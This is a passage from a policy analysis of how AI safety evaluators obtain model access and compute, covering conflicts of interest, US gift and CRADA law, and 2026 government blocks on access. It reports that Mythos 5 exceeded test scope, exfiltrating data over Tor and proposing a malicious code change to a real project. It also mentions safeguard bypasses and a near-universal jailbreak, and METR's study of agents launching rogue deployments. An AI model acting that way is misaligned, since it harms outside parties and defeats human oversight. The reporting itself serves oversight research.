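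The Alignment Project is less exposed to conflicts of interest than AISI's testing, because most alignment research does not assess a particular product and developers want the results for their own use. But AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so it publishes findings about the company while benefiting from its support for the project. AISI can limit the problem by separating the staff who deal with donors from the staff who write evaluations.

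### The American centre's agreements

CAISI's access goes back to August 2024, when its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also work together to study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

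The announcement does not mention payment in either direction or a minimum time for testing. The government still gets to see a model early, and the company gets expert testing it could not hire elsewhere, from people who may have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks.

After an executive order in June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, with government reviews of up to 30 days. It finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. If these are calendar days, the limit is about 21 working days, roughly twice the time METR had with Opus 5.5, but a review could be much shorter.

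As long as the text is secret, outsiders can't check which versions of a model the government receives, who pays for the computing or whether anyone will publish the results. They also can't tell how voluntary the framework is in practice. By mid-2026, the US government had begun to control the launch of the most capable models, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to launch on time has a strong reason to agree to a test that the law doesn't require.

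Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not stop a company from choosing its own evaluator. Besides METR, Anthropic works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

CAISSI pays its staff and running costs from a budget of about $10 million a year. Buying $600,000 of tokens at commercial prices would use 6% of that budget. Free tokens would therefore be worth much more to CAISSI than to AISI as a share of each institute's budget.

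The US institute has also sought testing capacity from private companies. In February 2025, it chose Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, as its first approved outside evaluator. The two planned to design tests together. Developers could then have Scale test their models, and could choose whether to share the results with the government.

This arrangement could provide more testing than the institute's own staff had time for, at little public cost. But Scale earned much of its revenue from the developers whose models it would test. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Anthropic's rule against evaluators owning shares in a developer would not cover a developer owning nearly half of an evaluator. A government that relies on a private evaluator needs to check who owns it,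 both before and after the contract starts.

### Credits for university researchers

University researchers usually apply to standard programmes with much smaller awards. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, which expired after 12 months. OpenAI reviewed applications every three months. Google Cloud offered up to $5,000 in research credits to faculty members and up to $1,000 to doctoral students. Anthropic had a programme for research on AI safety and alignment and reviewed applications monthly.

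These programmes are easier to enter than a testing partnership because researchers need a good proposal but not a negotiated contract or a secure office. However, recipients normally have to follow the same usage rules as other customers, which can hinder research on how models respond to harmful requests.

The companies also decide which proposals to support. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that company access programmes are a poor substitute for independent access because they have too little funding, represent too few researchers and are not independent of the companies' interests. The funding problem is greatest for tests of AI agents, which use far more tokens than a set of short questions.

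GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices were $5 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $30 per million output tokens (what it writes), according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. An agent uses many input tokens because it rereads much of its earlier work at each step. If one attempt at a task used a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it would cost $8 before any discounts, with $5 for input and $3 for output.

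A $1,000 credit would pay for 125 such attempts, which is enough to measure roughly how often an agent succeeds at a common task, but not to find rare misbehaviour. If the agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a team with 125 attempts has an 88% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 attempts and cost $24,000. To spend that much, a small group would have to give up something else, such as several months of a research assistant's time, while a group with an allowance like METR's could run the test without changing its budget.

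## Rules on what agencies and evaluators may accept

US agencies can't accept whatever companies offer them. An agency needs specific permission in a statute before it adds outside funds to its budget, as O'Reilly's *The Antideficiency Act Answer Book* explains. Lawyers call this the rule against augmentation. Congress limits an agency's activities by deciding how much it may spend, and an agency that added private money to its budget could do more than Congress had approved.

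The rule applies even to small sums. In 1937, the sponsor of a public works project in Louisiana contributed $60 to supplement federal funds. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, found in *Authority to Accept Cash Donations or Contributions* (1937) that no law let the government accept the money. Agencies also need express permission from Congress to accept a gift if the donor expects something from the government in return, according to Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*.

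A separate provision of the U.S. Code bars officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten human life or property. Routine government work counts as an emergency only if stopping it would create an imminent threat. Government lawyers have long read the ban as aimed at people who work unasked and later demand payment, so a written agreement that a service is free can take it outside the ban. An agency's legal position is still stronger if its own statute mentions services.

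### What each agency's gift power covers

Under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, NSF, which leads NAIRR, can acquire property by gift or loan, use unpaid personnel, and arrange for organisations to carry out research without either side paying the other. The law doesn't mention cloud credits. The power to make unpaid arrangements seems the closest fit, because a company that lets researchers use its machines transfers no property to NSF.

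NSF has less freedom to accept cash. Donors can require only that it spend their money on its general purposes, unless they are funding prizes for basic research. Anthropic probably couldn't have given NSF cash for climate researchers alone, but it could reserve access to Claude for them. A company that wants a say in what researchers study therefore has a legal reason to give computing instead of money.

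The Department of Energy leads much of the Genesis Mission. According to the U.S. Code, Congress repealed the department's general power to accept gifts of property in 1996, but a 1992 provision still lets the Energy Secretary accept "lands, buildings, equipment, and other contributions from public and private sources". Cloud credits could count as "other contributions", though a strict reader might limit the phrase to things like land and equipment. The Code also contains a 1974 gift power for the department's predecessor, but it is unclear whether the department relies on it.

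NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is covered by the Commerce Department's authority to accept gifts. The statute, *Acceptance of gifts and bequests for purposes of the Department* in the U.S. Code, covers property and money but does not mention services. Congress has mentioned services in other gift laws. The Education Secretary may accept them under 20 USC 3481, and 42 USC 7705c allows them for the federal earthquake programme despite the ban on voluntary services.

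The Department of Commerce's ethics office tells officials not to ask for or accept gifts of services in its checklist, *Guidelines for Soliciting Gifts and Support* (2022). A donated GPU server would be property, but API tokens look more like a service because the model stays on the developer's machines. If tokens are a service, CAISI can't accept them as an ordinary gift and needs another legal basis.

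### Donors with business before the agency

Even when Commerce has the power to accept a gift, it may have to refuse. The Department of Commerce's *Gifts and Bequests* (2009) sets three conditions:

- The gift must help the department's work.
- It must be a real gift and not payment for something the donor wants.
- It must not lead a reasonable person who knows the facts to question the integrity of the department's programmes.

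To apply the last test, officials consider the donor's identity, the gift's value, and the sensitivity of any pending matter that affects the donor. The Commerce Secretary must personally approve gifts worth more than $35,000. A gift covering a $24,000 test for one rare behaviour, like the one described earlier, would fall below that limit, but a gift covering two such tests would exceed it.

Model access can also fail the second condition. When the American centre signed its first testing agreements in 2024, it planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers. If a developer supplies a model partly to get that advice, the arrangement looks more like an exchange than a gift.

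The Department of Commerce's *Leveraging Resources* (2026) advises agencies to refuse, in most circumstances, gifts from their contractors, grantees and licensees, from companies in an industry they regulate, and from anyone with an interest in a controversial matter before them. NIST does not regulate AI developers, but a developer has an interest in CAISI's tests of its model, and a test could become controversial if it threatened to delay a launch.

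For these purposes, "agency" usually means one part of Commerce, such as NIST, not the whole department. Under the 2026 guidance, NIST might therefore not have to count Nvidia as a licensee, because a different part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports of advanced AI chips. The 2009 order is broader and directs officials to consider matters pending anywhere in the department, so a large gift from Nvidia to NIST could still raise questions.

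Commerce officials may ask companies for gifts, but they must approach a wide range of companies and promise donors no special benefits. In almost all cases, they may contact each potential donor only once. These rules suit a conference that many companies could sponsor, but they suit model testing badly, because only OpenAI can grant access to an unreleased OpenAI model and testers need to talk to its staff repeatedly.

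These American rules don't apply to UK AISI, which is part of a British government department, but they would make some of its arrangements difficult. If OpenAI offered CAISI a sum like the £5.6 million it pledged to AISI's Alignment Project, the Commerce Secretary would have to approve it, and officials would have to explain why a reasonable person shouldn't worry about CAISI's tests of OpenAI's models.

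### Cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can avoid many of these problems because it sets up a joint project instead of a gift. Under the U.S. Code, a company may contribute money, staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property to a project with a federal laboratory. The laboratory may contribute any of these except money. The project must be specified research that fits the laboratory's mission, and the agency can't use a CRADA as a purchasing contract.

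Because the law mentions services, a CRADA could cover both free tokens and access to an unreleased model. A laboratory may also use a partner's money to hire people for the project, and these hires don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. A developer could therefore pay for government staff to test its model, which would be a much greater conflict of interest than free tokens.

The CRADA law leaves most such conflicts to the agencies. They must check that their employee conduct rules cover the situations likely to arise, such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the agency. If an agency can't resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose changes to Congress. The law doesn't apply a test like Commerce's reasonable-person test to the partner's contribution.

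A CRADA also affects what an agency can publish. The agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from the company. It may also withhold results of the joint research for up to five years, even from people who file freedom of information requests, if those results would have been confidential had they come from the company. Suppose OpenAI told CAISI how a safeguard worked, and CAISI then found a way around it. CAISI couldn't publish OpenAI's confidential description, but it could publish its own finding. It might also be able to withhold that finding for five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

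The company must also have the option of an exclusive licence, for an agreed field of use, to anything laboratory staff invent under the agreement. The government keeps the right to use the invention. But if CAISI and a developer invented a patentable way to detect dangerous behaviour, the developer might be able to stop other evaluators from using it in that field. CAISI could reduce this risk by agreeing on a narrow field before work begins.

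It is unclear how far these terms apply to CAISI's testing. NIST called its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding and didn't mention CRADAs in its announcement, though a CRADA can cover the kind of joint research it described.

The Department of Commerce says it can also run joint projects with nonprofits and public bodies if all parties share the costs fairly. CAISI could use this power for a study with METR or a university, but not with a commercial developer.

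### The evaluators' own rules

Nonprofit evaluators don't need permission from Congress to accept gifts, so they have more freedom than agencies to decide which ones would compromise them. METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI all work with AI companies but have set different limits on what they accept from them.

METR's rule against money from AI companies and their employees was once less strict. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from some AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. These employees often own shares in their companies, so even a personal donation may come from someone who would lose money if METR published a harsh report.

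METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding lets METR choose the most promising research and helps keep its findings accurate. A drawback of the stricter rule is that it excludes wealthy people who understand the work. In the earlier post, METR said fundraising somewhat limited its hiring, particularly because it competed with AI companies for staff. This is probably less of a problem since METR's successful fundraising in 2026.

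Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes nearly the opposite view of payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries. Apollo generally asks clients for the market price of its work. It refuses any payment that depends on the result and bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

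Apollo also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This makes sense if the danger is that an evaluator may feel it owes a donor goodwill, since a client that pays the market price for a defined piece of work gets equal value in return. But a client can hire someone else next time, so Apollo still has an incentive to keep clients happy, even though it bans payment by result.

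Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs tests such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, also accepts paid work from developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000 and the organisations Epoch has worked with, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The listed organisations include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as METR, for which Epoch worked on a software engineering benchmark.

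Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that philanthropic donations fund public research rather than subsidise its partners. Apollo also sees low prices as a problem, because it wants evaluation to become a sustainable business.

Epoch's investments are harder to defend. It holds AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for an organisation that studies AI trends, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in an industry whose products it tests. If the portfolio includes Google's parent company, for example, Epoch owns part of a developer whose models it has evaluated. If Epoch published its individual holdings, readers could judge how serious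 the conflict is.

### Whether free tokens are a subsidy

The published rules of Apollo and Epoch don't mention free tokens. METR's rules do, and METR accepts free tokens from AI companies but not money. This distinction is easiest to defend when METR uses a company's tokens to test that company's models.

If METR had to pay to test an unreleased OpenAI model, its donors' money would go to OpenAI, and OpenAI would earn more the more thoroughly METR tested. It seems fairer for OpenAI to cover this cost, just as a company doesn't charge its auditor for the time its staff spend finding documents. METR gains little from free tokens except the ability to do the test. Apollo's position supports a stronger conclusion, since a developer that ought to pay for an evaluator's work ought to supply the tokens too.

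The case is weaker for the tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering. If its engineers use Claude to write internal software, they could instead buy the same tokens from Anthropic or use another company's model, so the gift frees money for salaries just as a cash donation would.

In its earlier fundraising post, METR listed free model access and donations from AI company employees among its conflicting incentives. It noted that several companies gave it access for research even when it wasn't evaluating their models. METR has since banned the employee donations but still accepts free model access.

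Donated tokens are a subsidy, but there are still good reasons to accept them for general research. Tokens may cost a developer much less than their list price, so an evaluator that paid full price could be using charitable money to add to an AI company's profit. METR's research also benefits the public, and METR could do less of it if it had to buy every token.

A useful test is whether the work requires tokens from that particular developer. Testing an OpenAI model requires OpenAI's tokens, whether or not OpenAI asked for the test, but writing METR's internal software doesn't. The tokens METR used to analyse confidential Anthropic data were closer to a cost of the assessment, since METR probably couldn't have used a competitor's model.

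METR could apply this test by using separate API keys for evaluations and for its own work. It could then publish the value of the tokens it received from each company for each purpose. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, but without these amounts readers can't tell whether the subsidy is trivial or a large part of its budget.

Other organizations already disclose or record similar support. The Department of Commerce requires officials to record the value of every gift, including gifts in kind, within 30 days of accepting it. If Epoch applied its $70,000 threshold for listing donations to tokens, an allowance as large as the one stolen from METR would be well above it.

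METR could also buy the tokens for its own research and engineering. Philanthropic funders sometimes pay for computing. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its compute budget. But heavy use would quickly exhaust a grant of that size, as the theft of METR's key showed.

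## How companies and governments can cut off access

An evaluator can lose access to computing or models in several ways, and paying for access prevents only some of them. Donated credits can expire, as OpenAI's credits for researchers did after 12 months. A donor that no longer wants to support a project can let its credits run out without announcing anything.

A developer can also cap how fast an evaluator sends requests. Looking for a misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 attempts, which would take 30 days at a hypothetical cap of 100 a day. An evaluator with only ten days could make 1,000 attempts and would have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour.

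A developer can suspend an account for breaking its terms of service. These terms usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but many safety tests consist of such attempts. An evaluator with a testing agreement has permission to make them, while a university researcher with an ordinary account usually doesn't.

A developer can also exclude an evaluator from testing a new model. The evaluator keeps its existing access, but that access becomes less useful as older models fall out of use.

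Finally, a government can forbid a company from sharing a model, or ask it not to. The US government did both in 2026. An evaluator can't solve this by paying for access, and the company may be unable to help even if it wants to.

### The US block of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

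Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes export controls on a single company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter was sent.

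The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Customers who used the models through another company also lost access. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. A researcher with AWS credits could still spend them on chips or other models, but not on these two.

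Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

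UK AISI had also criticised Fable's safeguards. On the day of the launch, the head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, wrote on X that the institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", The Stack reported. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. In its account of the block, Anthropic names only the Amazon report as the cause.

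On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Evaluators who relied on Fable had lost 12 weekdays of access, more than the ten business days METR had for its whole evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

The European Union spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, a US university laboratory would have had to bar its foreign students from using them.

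The government continued to influence who could use new models after it lifted the controls. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners who received their most sensitive models, though the White House called participation voluntary.

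### How UK AISI lost early access

AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The model had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all related evaluations.

AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August. In nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, so the report was awkward for both AISI and Anthropic.

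Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic didn't directly explain why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

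AISI lost its chance to influence Mythos 5.1's safeguards before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had changed its defences in response to earlier government tests, and that a later review can find problems only after the product is in use. AISI couldn't use its £66 million budget to buy access after the launch either, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved American organisations.

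On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior US official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

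The companies had launched three more models on 22 September: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) linked the request to these launches and called it the institute's second blow that month.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office said AISI still worked closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and noted that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

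The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that by 11 October the White House had reversed its position and AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The change didn't oblige developers to cooperate; *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as permission to do so.

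On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported results from pre-release tests of models including Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model Anthropic withheld in September. Anthropic had therefore given the institute early access to the newer model.

### Who made each decision

The US government was behind most of the interruption, but Anthropic also made choices of its own.

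| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department |
| 12 June | All other users lost them too | Anthropic, because it couldn't check nationality |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations | Anthropic, while coordinating access with the US government |
| Reported 24 September | OpenAI and Anthropic were to hold new models back from AISI | White House, by request |
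| Reported 11 October | The White House dropped the request | White House, after British lobbying |
| Reported 2 December | AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release | Anthropic, with no White House request in the way |

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from other foreign bodies as well as AISI, so the September decision may not have been retaliation for AISI's report on Mythos 5, even though it came four weeks after that report. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had published no such report, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September but didn't have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. And after AISI criticised Fable's safeguards in June, it still had Mythos 5 to test in July.

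Anthropic and AISI kept working together after the dispute. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own investigation of the July incident alongside an independent report by AISI. If Anthropic had wanted to punish AISI for its findings, it would have had little reason to draw more attention to them. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, which had no reason to retaliate on Anthropic's behalf.

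The government's explanation doesn't fully account for AISI testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. If the White House was already asking for every new model to go to American testers first, those testers may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it too. Or the request may have come later, and Anthropic may have held Mythos 5.1 back on its own initiative because it feared another block like the one in June. Either way, concern about the US government explains Anthropic's decision better than anger at AISI does.

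A request has less legal force than an export control order, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously because the government had forced it to shut down its newest products less than three months earlier. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had complained in June that the administration was deciding who got new models company by company, with no law or process. Without a written rule, an evaluator doesn't know what to appeal or when its access might return.

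### What social media companies did to researchers

Social media researchers have more experience of losing access to a company's systems. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. The project's volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them and information about how advertisers had targeted them.

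Facebook cited privacy, saying the extension collected data without permission, including data about people who hadn't agreed to take part. It also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but an FTC official replied within days that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The researchers had collected the advertisements from volunteers, but they also used Facebook's own research tools, which they lost along with their accounts.

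In February 2023, Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, announced that it would end free access to its API, which thousands of researchers used to collect posts. Musk said bot operators and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free service. Prices for large-scale access later reportedly started at about $42,000 a month. The price ended many academic projects, even though Twitter hadn't singled out its critics.

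Both companies gave reasons that could apply to AI. An AI developer could cite privacy or security when it suspends a researcher's account, and the reason might be genuine, because a safety researcher and a criminal can send a model the same requests. The image generator Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could produce close copies of film stills. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues warned that fear of suspension discourages legitimate safety testing. They proposed a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings.

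Facebook, Twitter and Midjourney restricted access to their own products, and none withdrew donated computing. Retaliation through donated computing would be harder to detect than a suspension, which comes with a notice the researcher can publish. When credits run out on schedule, the researcher can't easily tell whether the donor didn't renew them because it was angry about a paper or because it had a smaller budget that year.

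### Weighing a finding against the risk of losing access

A supplier can influence an evaluator without ever cutting off its access, because the evaluator may hold back a finding to avoid the risk. An evaluator that weighs only costs and benefits would publish an unwelcome finding if

*V > p × A*

where *V* is the value of publishing the finding, *p* is the added chance of losing access because of it, and *A* is the value of that access. The value of publishing includes the benefit to the public, if the evaluator cares about it, and the evaluator's reputation for honesty.

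Suppose an evaluator gets everything it needs from one company that both develops models and runs a cloud. The figures here are invented. Each year, the evaluator receives $400,000 of general computing, $600,000 of free tokens and privileged access that it values at $3 million, for a total of $4 million. It values publishing a particular finding at $380,000 and thinks doing so would add a 10% chance of losing all of this support.

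The expected loss is 10% of $4 million, or $400,000, so the evaluator does not publish. Free public computing would replace the $400,000 of general computing and leave $3.6 million at risk. The expected loss would fall to $360,000, so the evaluator would publish. The table also shows the effect of a public grant that covers the tokens.

| Support from public funds | Value still at risk | Expected loss at 10% | Highest added risk at which it would publish |
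|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | $400,000 | 9.5% |
| General computing | $3.6 million | $360,000 | 10.6% |
| General computing and tokens | $3.0 million | $300,000 | 12.7% |

Public computing changes the decision in this example only because the finding was almost worth publishing without it. If the added chance of losing access were 20%, the evaluator would stay silent in all three cases. Most of what it could lose is privileged access, which no public data centre can supply. The grant for tokens would help only if the developer were still willing to sell them.

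Rising computing costs are squeezing the researchers who evaluate frontier models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Public computing reduces donors' leverage more for evaluators who have little privileged access. If a university group studies open-weight models on donated chips, a donor might have nothing to withdraw except general computing. In that case, free public machines would remove almost all of the donor's leverage.

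A government that might cut off access for its own reasons can weaken a company's threat to do so. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the US government will end the evaluator's access whatever the evaluator publishes. The evaluator then has only a 75% chance of keeping the access that the company could take away, so its expected loss from publishing falls from $400,000 to $300,000, and it publishes even without public computing. The threat isn't weakened if the government would be reacting to the finding, since that reaction would be part of *p*.

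The inequality leaves out some of what evaluators care about. They value access partly because it leads to findings they can publish. If an evaluator suppressed every unwelcome result, its access would be much less useful to the public, and perhaps to its funders. An evaluator can also take a course between full publication and silence, such as softening its wording or delaying publication.

AISI published its report on Mythos 5 even though Anthropic could have responded by withholding its next model. AISI may have thought it very important to inform the public, or thought retaliation unlikely. It also had to deal with an incident that had affected people outside the institute, so staying silent could have done AISI serious harm if others had revealed the incident.

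### What limits a supplier's leverage

A company that cuts off an evaluator can damage its own reputation. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, news coverage began within about a week, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in the UK feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. A company that presents itself as careful about safety has more to lose from such coverage. But the public can notice a missing test only if it expected one, so a small evaluator that loses access may get little attention.

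Evaluators are also less vulnerable to a cut-off if they work with several developers. The American testing centre had agreements with five by May 2026: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If the evaluator in the example got equal shares of its $4 million in support from five companies, each could withdraw only $800,000. A 10% chance of losing one company's support would have an expected cost of $80,000, far less than the $380,000 the evaluator gains from publishing.

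Working with several developers only partly protects AISI against losing access. AISI can't learn what Mythos 5.1 can do by testing GPT-6 Astra. Working with several developers also gives little protection against a government that has power over several of them at once, as the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. AISI would be less exposed if more leading developers were based outside the United States, or if more of the strongest models were open-weight.

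Governments can bargain in ways that nonprofits can't. British lobbying helped restore AISI's access within weeks. After the June block, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would address the source of the 2026 interruptions, since a contract with Anthropic can't override an American export order.

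Governments can also pass laws that compel access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Even with such a law, Britain would have trouble forcing an American company to hand over a model that the US government had forbidden it to export.

As customers, governments can offer or withhold contracts, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the extent and limits of that power. Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to some military uses of its models, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

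The government still wanted Anthropic's models. About two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Chatham House noted that Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations.

Government pressure can also lead companies to donate more compute. On the day the June controls ended and Anthropic got its products back, it promised US agencies earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Anthropic might have offered some of this anyway, since it had worked with the government on testing for almost two years. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises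 the wider concern that governments could use safety restrictions as political leverage over industry.

The Commerce Department also had a conflict of interest. It imposed the controls on Anthropic, and it includes the American testing centre, which stood to benefit from the promised computing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter, and under department rules he would also have to approve the computing if the department treated it as a gift worth more than $35,000.

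## Whether dependence changes what evaluators report

An evaluator that fears losing access can protect itself without suppressing a finding, by publishing it later, wording it more mildly, or studying something else. The company can also affect the evidence directly, by redacting a report or working only with evaluators it likes.

| Route of influence | What happens | What an outside reader can see |
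|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The evaluator studies what the company will open up | The topics it published on, not those it dropped |
| Tone | The evaluator softens its wording | Only the final wording |
| Redaction | The company removes evidence | Gaps, if the evaluator marks them |
| Timing | The evaluator publishes after a launch or a repair | The dates, but rarely the reason for a delay |
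| Comparisons left out | The evaluator avoids ranking companies | That there is no ranking |
| Who stays in the field | The company renews access for some evaluators and not others | Very little |

All of these can have innocent explanations. A delay may give a company time to fix a security flaw, and a redaction may keep a dangerous method secret. An evaluator's own account of its decisions is therefore especially useful evidence, and METR has published one.

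### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small ones, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' defences.

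METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. But a month later, it still needed OpenAI's legal and communications teams to approve its text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

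The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

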